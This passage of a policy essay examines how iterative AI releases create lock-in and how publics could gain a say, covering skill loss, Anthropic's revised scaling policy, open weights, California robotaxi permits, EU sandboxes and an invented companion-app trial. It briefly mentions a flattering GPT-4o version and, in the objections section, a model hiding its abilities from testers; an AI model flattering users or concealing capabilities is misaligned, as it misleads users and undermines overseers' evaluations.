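People can become dependent on a system by growing attached to it, as GPT-4o's subscribers did, or by losing the ability to do without it. The loss of a skill is harder to notice because it doesn't show until the system is gone. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. Doctors found such growths in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of patients examined without it in the three months after. The study was not randomised, so something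 else, such as a heavier workload, may explain part of the fall.

A measurable sign of this dependence is that people do worse without the system than they did before they had it. A school could check by having pupils write one essay a term by hand and comparing the results with those of earlier years.

Organisations become dependent on a system by rearranging themselves around it. A translation agency that uses a chatbot alongside its freelancers can drop the chatbot next month, but not once the freelancers have retrained for other work. In a much larger case, Anthropic (2026) has announced that the accounting firm KPMG is building Claude into its core business and making it available to more than 276,000 employees. Access alone does not lock KPMG in, since some of those employees may hardly use Claude. The firm would be locked in if it no longer had the staff or procedures to do the work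 another way. It could test this by running one department without AI for a week each year.

Competition between developers protects customers from depending on a single supplier, but not necessarily from depending on the technology. A firm may be able to replace Claude with ChatGPT in an afternoon and still be unable to work without a chatbot.

### Money already committed

In "Our principles", Altman defends "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" as part of making AI available to everyone. Such purchases also make it expensive to wait. If a company spends $10 billion on chips that last five years, the chips lose about $5.5 million in value every day, whether or not the company has a new model to run on them. A six-month halt would waste about $1 billion if the chips sat idle, though the company could often use them for other work, such as running older models.

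Collingridge described another trap, the hedging circle. Fearing a shortage, energy planners forecast high growth in demand and built power stations to meet it. Consumers responded to the plentiful supply by using more electricity, and the planners took this as proof that their forecast had been right. AI companies could fall into the same circle if they filled new data centres by offering cheap or free services and then cited the resulting use as evidence that society needed the data centres.

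Investors' expectation of a return can also lock a company into a release. When the heads of Anthropic and xAI backed a slower pace in September 2026, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and Elon Musk's xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its work, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. One sign of such lock-in would be a company warning investors in its disclosures that delaying a release might leave it unable to pay for computing power it had already ordered. Eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model, which suggests that it had not reached that point.

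### Competition and Anthropic's dropped pledge

The first version of Anthropic's safety policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped this general pledge. Anthropic gave competition as a reason.

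Anthropic attributed the change to a collective action problem: all developers might gain if everyone held back, but one that held back alone would not achieve much. The company argued in its policy that if a careful developer stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace, though it conceded that this had not happened yet. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive was blunter with TIME, doubting that unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

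The new policy still provides for delay in two situations. If Anthropic has a significant lead with a highly capable model, it will delay as long as necessary to contain catastrophic risks, but only while it keeps the lead, which a long delay would use up. It will also delay if it needs to catch up with its competitors' safety measures, provided it has strong evidence that all of them can make a good case that their models are safe. Even with only five competitors and an independent 80% chance of getting that evidence about each, Anthropic would have about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of getting it about all five.

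Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke a commitment. Anthropic says in its defence that it could have kept the pledge in name by making the later safety requirements easy to meet, but chose to admit the difficulty instead. It deserves credit for that, but the pledge still proved easier to withdraw than a widely used product would be. Anthropic's list of versions shows that it had revised the policy three more times by 26 May.

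In July, employees of the leading developers asked for a way to slow down together. Their open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", had 1,134 signatories at its launch on 28 July, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Willison later gave the figure as 1,324. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development, in which AI helps to build AI. It acknowledged that the world currently "lacks the technical and governance tools" to do this (Fortune, 2026). According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the letter did not call for a stop or a pause. The signatories wanted "the option to buy time" (Reece, 2026). Iterative deployment assumes that society already has this option, and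 many of the people building the systems evidently doubted it.

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. He proposed placing outside evaluators permanently inside each company, then agreeing on common limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally seeking an agreement with other governments. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his belief that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger. Altman agreed that the industry needed to slow down. Musk also backed Amodei, but according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead.

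Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the others do, so an agreement to slow down will not last unless someone enforces it. But if Amodei, Altman and Musk would slow down once they were sure their rivals were doing the same, they are in an assurance game, and trustworthy evaluators could achieve much of what a law would. The executives' statements fit both descriptions, and only their conduct after receiving such assurance would show which is right.

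Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic helps drive the race it wants to slow, because competing at the frontier to set an example on safety also leads others to compete.

Rivalry between states makes agreement harder. Amodei insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he supports restricting China's access to advanced chips. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's development. Chip controls may protect the American lead, but they probably also make the Chinese government less willing to join an agreement.

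Competition has locked a developer in when its safety rules make exceptions based on what rivals do. Anthropic's policy now makes some delays depend on its competitors, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has had a similar exception since April 2025.

### Weights that nobody can recall

The other sources of lock-in build up over months or years, but publishing a model's weights makes a release irreversible almost at once. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted the weights online. A few months earlier Meta had withdrawn a public demonstration of its Galactica model after three days because it wrote convincing nonsense about science, but people could still download the weights. Even GPT-2, which OpenAI released in stages, could not be recalled once the company published the full weights in November 2019.

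OpenAI wrote in 2025 that anyone sharing a model's weights should consider how a malicious person might modify the model, for instance by training it further. That August, before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models, the company trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that it stayed below the company's "High" threshold. The test was sensible, but it could cover only the methods known at the time, and copies of the weights will still exist when people invent better methods.

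Publishing a model's weights also has a democratic advantage, because users no longer depend on the developer. People who liked GPT-4o could have kept using it if OpenAI had released its weights. Willison reports that Anthropic, which often warns about misuse, says it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models. Governments could still forbid companies to sell services based on a dangerous published model, and a model that nobody improves soon becomes outdated. But governments cannot withdraw the weights, so anyone who wants a say in the decision must have it before the weights are published.

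### Is there time to adapt?

OpenAI argued in 2023 that gradual release gives institutions time to adapt, but it did not specify how much time they would need. Neither did Altman when he returned to the point in April 2026.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The European Commission could first enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, 44 months later, even though it had proposed the Act in April 2021. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

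Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, counts 17 changes of lead among AI models from February 2024 to June 2026, or about one every seven weeks. At that rate, the lead would change about 27 times in 44 months.

The comparison overstates the problem for lawmakers, because a new leading model may be only slightly better than the last and one law can cover a whole class of systems. But the pace does matter for evidence about particular models. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial of whether its models could help people with dangerous biology, and reported that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. A school that revises its exams once a year faces about seven new leading models between revisions.

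In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to greet another tree. He writes that within four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

Anthropic's experience bears on OpenAI's claim. The company had hoped that evidence of its models reaching set danger levels would persuade governments to act. Two and a half years later, it reported that the levels had proved too ambiguous for this and that governments had been slow to act. It also credited voluntary policies like its own with helping to shape the laws in California, New York and the EU that require developers to publish safety frameworks. Experience with AI did lead to regulation, but more slowly than the systems changed. Society could keep up better if developers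 timed releases by what schools and regulators need, but competition gives them a reason to time releases by what their rivals do.

### Releases that people did undo

On 31 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's launch, Italy's data protection authority announced that OpenAI must stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked the service in the country. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after the company had explained its use of personal data more fully, given Europeans a form for objecting to the use of their data in training, and asked Italian users to confirm their age. The authority needed no new law because European data protection rules already applied. Those rules let it demand changes on privacy and age checks, but not on ChatGPT's effects on homework or jobs.

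The block caused limited disruption. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half over the first two working days and then recovered. Interest in tools for getting round the block rose at the same time, so some of the recovery may have come from people who had regained access to ChatGPT. A four-week block would probably cause more disruption now that many more people and firms use chatbots, but no country has tried one on that scale.

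The American restrictions of June 2026 show that governments can still act against a new model. Anthropic's customers lost two models for several weeks, and Fortune reports that OpenAI had to postpone part of GPT-5.6's release and limit access to it because officials judged it similarly capable. Customers could use older models in the meantime, which limited the disruption.

Companies have also abandoned systems after years of wide use. In 2021 Facebook switched off a face-recognition system it had run for about a decade, and promised to delete the face data of more than a billion people.

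Older technologies suggest that even very costly lock-in can be reversed. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that history refutes the most extreme version of Collingridge's dilemma. Americans put millions of dirty cars on the road before their government made manufacturers clean them up. Yearly deaths from respiratory illness caused by American coal-fired power fell from an estimated 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010, as controls tightened. But such corrections can take decades. American drivers could buy leaded petrol from 1923, and the government did not ban it for road vehicles until 1996. Genus and Stirling note that a leading scientist's work had set a mistaken limit for safe exposure to lead. That scientist, Robert Kehoe, worked for the industry.

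The article also explains why AI may be harder to control than exhaust fumes. Governments control a technology well when they understand how it causes harm, as they did with pollutants, or when a few expert organisations run it under strict routines, as in aviation. They do worse when the risks depend on how people react or when the technology's abilities are broad and loosely defined, and both are true of a general chatbot. Late control also works only if the harm can be repaired afterwards, and a law passed in ten years cannot restore schooling that today's pupils lose.

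### Which releases are faits accomplis?

A release is a fait accompli if refusing it has become unreasonably burdensome by the time those affected can first decide about it. Governments can prevent this by letting them decide earlier or by slowing the growth of dependence on the release.

| Release | When does refusal become very costly? | When can those affected first decide? | Fait accompli? |
|---|---|---|---|
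| A trial among staff or in a few schools | Not while the trial stays small | Before the next stage, if the organisers allow it | No |
| One new model on the developer's computers | Probably not for months or years, while alternatives remain | Within weeks, where an authority already has the power | Usually not |
| A powerful model with published weights | On the day of publication | Usually after publication | Yes, unless a public body approved it beforehand |
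| Chatbots as a whole | Gradually; nobody has measured when | August 2026 for the EU's rules on the models themselves | Largely |

With ChatGPT's weekly audience above a billion, no democratic government could remove chatbots from daily life without excessive disruption, and no public body decided whether they should become part of it. Yet developers could have withdrawn any single model along the way, because customers could have switched to the previous one or to a rival's. Iterative deployment can therefore produce a fait accompli without any single irreversible step. Refusing any one release is easy but changes little, while people and institutions come to depend on the series as a whole.

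Institutions can still restrict particular uses of AI. A school can keep chatbots out of its exams, a hospital can require doctors to practise without AI, and a legislature can ban software that digitally undresses strangers in photographs, as the EU has done. Such rules can prevent further harm, but the harm is permanent for women whose pictures have already spread, even though the feature that caused it was easy to remove.

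## Ways to give the public a part in staged release

A government can act before harm is done by requiring a company to get permission for each stage of a release. California already does this for self-driving cars, and its experience includes a public hearing, a city's ignored warnings and a permit that officials withdrew overnight.

### Permits for self-driving cars

A company that wants to run driverless taxis in California needs permission from two state agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars can drive safely, and on which streets, at what hours and in what weather. The Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may carry passengers. The commission's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023) sets out the steps for getting its permission. Companies may give free rides in the pilot programmes and charge for rides in the deployment programmes. Both types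 of programme have one version with a safety driver in the car and one without.

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, received the first permit to charge for driverless rides in June 2022. The California Public Utilities Commission's *CPUC Issues First Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Deployment Permit* lists the permit's limits: 30 cars, selected streets in San Francisco, at most 30 miles an hour, only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., and never in heavy rain or fog. That December, Cruise asked to charge for rides throughout the city at any hour.

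Anyone could object, and San Francisco's transport agencies and disability office did. Emergency calls had alerted them to 92 unplanned stops by driverless cars in seven months, most of them involving Cruise. Cars had blocked buses and driven over a fire hose. The city wanted the commission to define measures of readiness and to publish the data for 30 days before any expansion. It also wanted the commission to keep the cars out of downtown at busy times and let the fleet grow only in fixed steps. Thirty-nine organisations and individuals wrote in support of Cruise, including groups representing blind people and wheelchair users.

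The commission's staff ruled that the city's arguments did not count as a protest, because a protest could not rest purely on policy objections or reopen earlier decisions. The commission discussed them anyway, but it set no limit on the fleet and refused to share its authority with cities. It dismissed the city's incident reports as "anecdotes". It also rejected a calculation that Cruise's cars injured people more often than human drivers do, because the figures covered only six months and about 790,000 miles.

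The commission was right about the statistics. If four injuries had occurred in that distance, one more would have raised the estimated rate by a quarter. But the city could see only redacted versions of the companies' operating reports, and it complained that nobody had to report unplanned stops. The commission admitted that its reporting rules might not reveal new dangers, yet it faulted the city for lacking evidence that those rules did not provide.

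The commission approved the expansion by three votes to one on 10 August 2023, after six and a half hours of public comment. Mission Local (2023) reports that people linked to the companies filled the hall in yellow "Safety for All" shirts, that some unions hoped for jobs servicing the cars, and that many more feared for drivers' livelihoods. The fire department had logged 55 incidents, and every member of the city's Board of Supervisors opposed the expansion. The dissenting commissioner wanted to wait until the companies had explained how they would keep cars away from emergencies. John Reynolds, who voted in favour, had been Cruise's lawyer until 2021, but the law barred him from such votes for only one year.

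Hope (2023), in *Cruise, Waymo Get OK for Self-Driving Taxi Fleets in San Francisco*, wrote that approval had looked like a fait accompli in May, when the California Public Utilities Commission published its draft, but that dissent then made it harder to win. The dissent delayed the vote without adding any of the limits the city had asked for. The hearing also came late for people on the street, because both companies could already run driverless cars across the city at all hours as long as the rides were free, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023). The vote was only about fares, but charging them would make a far larger fleet worthwhile.

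San Francisco asked the commission to suspend its decision. On 2 October a Cruise car seriously injured a pedestrian, and KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco* (2023) reports that the company failed to disclose full details of the collision. On 24 October, 75 days after the vote, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits with immediate effect. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists unsafe vehicles and misrepresented safety information among the grounds. The suspension had no end date, but Cruise could still test with a safety driver. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

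The state could undo the release at once because it had kept the power to do so and its regulations already stated the grounds. But it acted only after an injury, although the city had been reporting near misses for more than a year.

California has since rewritten its rules. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced that companies must drive 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before they can apply to operate commercially. They must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that the cars are safe, and report when their cars get stuck. The DMV can limit a fleet's size or area if public safety requires it. Local emergency officials can order cars out of a danger zone, and the company then has two minutes to direct them to leave. These rules, which came nearly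 three years after the vote, address much of what San Francisco complained about.

In August 2026 the commission let Waymo, the Google sister company that had won approval alongside Cruise, expand its service to 18 counties. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo wins approval for drastic expansion in Los Angeles, Bay Area regions* (2026) reports that Waymo had driven more than 220 million driverless miles, with 94% fewer serious-injury collisions by the company's own estimate. Engadget's *Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego* (2026) reports that officials had suspended the application before approving it. The staged system did produce knowledge, since a far longer record than Cruise had in 2023 supported this expansion. But San Francisco's residents, who gave much of the early warning, had no vote on the next stage.

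### Users or citizens

Jack Stilgoe, who studies technology policy at University College London, helped run a British public dialogue on self-driving vehicles. He has said that developers use public roads as their laboratories. In *Rejecting acceptance*, Stilgoe and Cohen (2021) criticise a common picture of public engagement in which people learn about a technology, come to accept it and then adopt it. In this picture, people are future users of a technology that is already settled, and the remaining question is how to overcome their reluctance.

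Users can tell a driverless taxi company whether they would ride in its cars, how long they would wait and what they would pay. As citizens, they can also ask whether the cars should have priority over buses, who pays when one blocks a fire engine, and whether the city should spend the money on trains instead. Blind people who wrote in support of Cruise wanted rides, but they were also arguing as citizens for equal access to the city. San Francisco's disability office, however, signed the city's objection. An organiser who counted only likely customers would have missed this disagreement.

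Stilgoe and other researchers argue in *Trials and tribulations* that trials of self-driving cars are, on their own, a poor guide to how cities might turn out. While a company wants to know whether its car stops at a red light, the city needs to know how thousands of such cars would affect its buses, which it can't learn from a trial with a few dozen.

Stilgoe applies the point to AI companies in a separate article, *AI has a democracy problem. Citizens’ assemblies can help*. He welcomes Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes for public input, but thinks the companies are interested in "questions of design, not regulation".

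### Europe's sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised space where a company can test a new product, sometimes in real conditions, before selling it. British financial regulators developed the idea for young technology firms, according to the German article *Regulatory Sandbox*. The EU's AI Act extends it to AI. The company and a public authority agree on a test plan. The authority monitors the test, gives advice and can suspend the test if it finds a serious risk that the company cannot reduce.

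The Act originally required every member state to have a sandbox by 2 August 2026. Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026), citing the European Parliament's research service, reports that by August 2025 only Spain had one in operation, while 16 countries had announced no plans. Spain's sandbox had accepted 12 high-risk systems. In July 2026 the EU moved the deadline back by a year, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The law firm CMS says that the AI Office may now run a sandbox for the whole EU.

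Common rules now also limit entry to systems that are new to the market or substantially changed, and let small firms take part free of charge, according to newmoney's *ΕΕ*, a Greek business report. In September the Commission proposed a non-binding recommendation on national sandboxes. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, sees it as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) describes the whole AI Act as a space for "perpetual experimentation and regulatory learning".

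Regulators and companies do most of the learning in a sandbox. If a hospital supplier tests software that ranks patients for treatment, the supplier gets legal advice and the authority learns how such software works. The authority writes a report at the end, but the public can read it only if both the authority and the company agree. The two sides also write the plan, and the Act does not give patients a part in writing it. Sandboxes are voluntary, so they are likely to appeal more to companies that want help with the rules than to those whose releases most need a trial.

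The AI Act's Advisory Forum gives the EU a separate channel for outside views. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that on 16 November the forum's members elected two chairs, one from a digital-rights group to represent non-commercial views and one from an AI company to represent commercial ones. The Commission had by then begun questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The forum's role so far is to advise, but with advance notice of sandbox plans it could ask for changes while a trial was still small.

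### Auditors, evaluators and an accord

An audit checks a company's conduct against a written standard, so its value depends on who wrote the standard. Illinois's SB 315 provides for outside audits of frontier developers. California's frontier AI law makes large developers disclose how much outside evaluators helped assess a new model, and protects employees who report catastrophic dangers. These measures make it harder for a company to break its own safety rules unnoticed. But if those rules cover only catastrophes, an honest auditor could approve the release of a chatbot that makes thousands of teenagers miserable. A legislature could close that gap by letting the public help write part of the standard. It could also have a regulator choose the auditor, so that the auditor is independent of the developer.

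In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to admit the embedded evaluators that Amodei had proposed. OpenAI promised to do the same and signed agreements with four organisations in November. Unlike an auditor who visits once a year, embedded evaluators can spot a problem before anyone outside the company is exposed to it. But they are unelected, and the company still decides what to do with their advice. A law could require the company to halt the next stage of release if an evaluator objected in writing, until a public body had ruled on the objection, perhaps within 30 days. This would give evaluators' warnings some force without letting them make the final decision, and the company could still proceed if it persuaded the public body.

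On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it, but the companies could embarrass rivals by pointing out a breach. It includes Nvidia, which sells chips, as well as companies that build models. But it gives people outside the companies no part in choosing the goals or stopping a release. An elected president's signature gives it some democratic standing, though Congress did not vote on it and a later president could drop it.

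### What became of citizens' recommendations

A citizens' assembly brings together people chosen by lot to reflect the population. Its members hear from experts and stakeholders, discuss the issue over several days and make recommendations. Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, count more than 1,000 such processes worldwide on all subjects. They report growing evidence that the discussions produce well-reasoned proposals and reduce polarisation, but call the processes slow, costly and hard to scale.

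Belgium held a citizens' panel on AI in early 2024, when it chaired the EU's Council of Ministers. Sixty randomly chosen residents met over three weekends and wrote recommendations for European AI policy. The European Parliament adopted the AI Act before they finished. Their recommendations could inform later policy, but no institution had to answer them point by point.

Britain's dialogue on self-driving vehicles had a similar weakness. The first of 21 recommendations in its independent evaluation, the UK government's *CAV Public Acceptability Dialogue* (2019), was that future dialogues should do more to track and achieve results, for example by meeting policymakers early to find out which decisions were still open. Stilgoe and Cohen conclude that dialogue can change established ideas about a technology, but only if policymakers are open to changing their own ideas.

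Ohren, Calderón Lüning and colleagues (2026), in *From Efficiency to Deliberation*, find this pattern well beyond AI. Many such processes remain one-off experiments with unclear mandates and little effect on policy. They cite a distinction between assemblies with real power and "tamed consultation", in which citizens lend symbolic legitimacy to a decision officials have already made. They also warn about how participants are chosen. An algorithm meant to select members fairly for a global assembly on climate change left out people from Pacific island states, some of the places most at risk.

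A citizens' assembly can lead to a change in the law without having the power to make it. Ireland's assembly recommended liberalising abortion law in 2017, a parliamentary committee examined the proposal, and voters approved the constitutional change in a referendum the next year. Parliament had agreed beforehand to consider the assembly's recommendations, and only a referendum could change the constitution. An assembly on AI releases would also need somewhere to send its proposals, such as an agency that must adopt them or publish reasons for refusing.

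| Arrangement | Who frames it? | Who is exposed, and on what terms? | Who sees the results? | Who can revise? | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's car permits | State agencies, after public comment | Everyone on the road, without individual consent | Agencies see more than the public | The agencies | Yes, as with Cruise |
| EU sandboxes | The company and an authority | People in a limited test | The authority; the public only by agreement | The authority can suspend the test | Usually, as wider sale has not begun |
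| Outside audits | Whoever writes the standard | No change | The auditor, and others if the law says so | The company or a regulator | Only if someone acts on the audit |
| Embedded evaluators | The company, by agreement | Outsiders, if the evaluators miss a danger | The evaluators; the public in part | The company | Yes, when they find a fault before release |
| White House accord | The companies and the president | No change | Auditors and company boards | The companies | The accord gives nobody that power |
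| Citizens' assemblies | Usually the organisers | Members can speak for those exposed | Usually everyone | Whoever receives the advice | Only if they meet early enough |

### An invented trial, step by step

In this hypothetical example with made-up numbers, a company wants to offer an AI companion, a chatbot designed to act as a friend, to 14- to 17-year-olds in one American state.

**Framing.** State law requires a permit for AI companions aimed at minors and gives the decision to the state's health commissioner, who answers to an elected governor. The commissioner's office chooses a panel of 24 people by lot from the students, parents, teachers and school counsellors of the participating districts. The company tells the panel that it hopes to reduce loneliness. Psychologists explain what they can measure, and critics describe what has gone wrong with other companions. The panel then settles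 on the hypothesis that, over one school year, the share of students who often feel lonely will rise by less than 2 percentage points compared with similar districts. The company thinks this limit is too strict, but the panel replies that in a district with 1,000 students, 2 points means 20 more students who often feel lonely.

Twelve districts volunteer. Researchers pair those with similar size, income and levels of loneliness, then toss a coin for each pair to decide which district gets the app first.

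A student can join the trial only if she and a parent agree, and she can leave on any day. Teachers may not make the app part of homework. Her classmates cannot stop her from using it, but their parents elect the school boards that volunteered. The researchers survey every student in the district, because a student who doesn't use the app may become lonelier when his best friend spends her evenings on it.

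**Observation.** A university team chosen by the commissioner runs the surveys, and the company pays for them through a fee to the commissioner. In September, January and June the team publishes the loneliness figures, the hours students spend on the app and the number of times it has referred someone to a crisis line. The researchers do not read private conversations without permission. They send questions to the company, which searches its logs and returns totals, and they check these against conversations students have volunteered.

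Under the stopping rule, the company must switch off the app within 24 hours if the team confirms that the app has encouraged a student to self-harm. The rule also requires the commissioner to end the trial if, by January, loneliness has risen at least 4 points more than in the other districts. The company can restart only with the commissioner's written permission, after the panel has heard what went wrong.

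In November, counsellors in one district notice that students are coming to school exhausted. They arrange for the app to close there at 10 p.m. and report the change with their reasons, as a rolling rule requires. The panel reviews the change in January and allows it to continue in that district for the rest of the year.

By June, loneliness in the six districts with the app has changed as follows, compared with their partners:

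| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in points | +3 | +1 | +4 | −1 | +2 | +3 |

The average is 12 ÷ 6 = 2 points, so the hypothesis has failed. If the app had no effect, each difference would have been just as likely to have the opposite sign, because a coin toss determined which district got the app. Six differences have 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations of signs, and only 3 of them give an average of 2 or more, so chance alone would produce a gap this large about 5% of the time.

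The commissioner refuses a statewide release and publishes her reasons. The district in pair 4 had closed the app at 10 p.m., which may explain why loneliness fell there, but one district is too little evidence to be sure. The panel recommends a second trial in new districts, with the app closing at 10 p.m. in every district. The commissioner can reject that advice if she explains why, and the company or a parent can challenge her decision in court.

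The commissioner can end the release by letting the permit expire at the end of June, so the company has to ask for a renewal. Students have known the date since September and can download their conversations. Because some of them will miss the app badly, the company's fee pays for counsellors over the summer. The districts kept their own counselling staff throughout.

Like the tutoring trial in twenty schools, this trial would miss slow effects. Participants' use of rival apps would also blur the comparison, so the researchers would have to ask about it in each survey.

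### Objections to public control

The most common objection is delay. If Waymo's estimate is right, its cars would have about 6 serious-injury collisions over a distance in which human drivers would have 100. A city that postponed those journeys for a year would therefore have about 94 more of these collisions, and the panel should take that harm into account. A legislature can shorten the delay by setting terms in advance for a whole class of systems, so that a company knows which trial to run and can begin it as soon as the product is ready. A standing panel would also save the months it takes to recruit a new one.

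Requiring a panel's permission doesn't work for urgent repairs. It would have been wrong, for example, to make OpenAI wait for a panel before withdrawing its flattering version of GPT-4o. Companies should need permission to start or widen a release, but never to stop one. Requiring permission also doesn't work for small, frequent updates, which would overwhelm any reviewer. Such updates need a rule about which changes count as a new release, though companies will always be tempted to describe their changes as small.

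A second worry is that ordinary people lack the expertise to take part. San Francisco's officials had professional staff and still got their statistics wrong, in the commission's view. But in the invented trial, students and parents chose how much extra loneliness was too much, while researchers decided how to measure it. Public money for independent experts would help a city or a parents' group argue its case better. Dividing the work this way works poorly when the question is whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or is hiding its abilities from its testers. Citizens can still say how much risk they will accept and who should bear it, but they have to rely on specialists to estimate the risk. If the specialists disagree widely, a lay panel has little to go on.

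Capture is harder to prevent. The people who understand an industry often come from it and hope to return, and Reynolds's vote was legal. It would help to have longer bans on officials voting on matters that involve a former employer, and to publish their meetings with companies. Choosing panel members by lot for a single term would also help, since companies could not know in advance whom to offer jobs. If affected groups had the right to sue, a company would need to do more than persuade one official. These protections are weakest for frontier models, because few people outside the companies can evaluate them and a government that wants the same models for its army or spies is not impartial.

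Some information must stay secret for a time, such as software flaws that nobody has repaired yet. But an agency can publish its decision and its reasons, and it can give a few panel members security clearance. An AI companion, an AI tutor or a driverless taxi involves little that needs to be confidential beyond personal data and some trade secrets. These measures are not enough when people cannot judge the release without the dangerous details, as with a model built mainly for hacking or military use. An elected committee meeting in private may then be the best available substitute, though the public would have to trust its members without seeing the evidence.

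The last objection, that a country which stops to consult its citizens will lose to rivals abroad, is mostly mistaken for products sold at home, because a permit rule applies to every seller. Waymo's newest taxis are minivans built by the Chinese company Zeekr, and they need Californian permits like any other car. A foreign companion app would face the same trial as an American one if the state could keep unlicensed versions out of app stores. Some teenagers would get around the restriction, but a company could not openly build a business on them.

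The objection is much stronger for models that companies or governments use to do research, write software or break into computers. A rival can benefit from such models without selling anything in the country that paused, and a foreign developer can publish a model's weights for anyone to download. A state that holds back alone can still protect its own schools and streets, but it can't slow the most capable systems elsewhere without an agreement that other governments will keep. Citizens there may have even less say over what their developers release.
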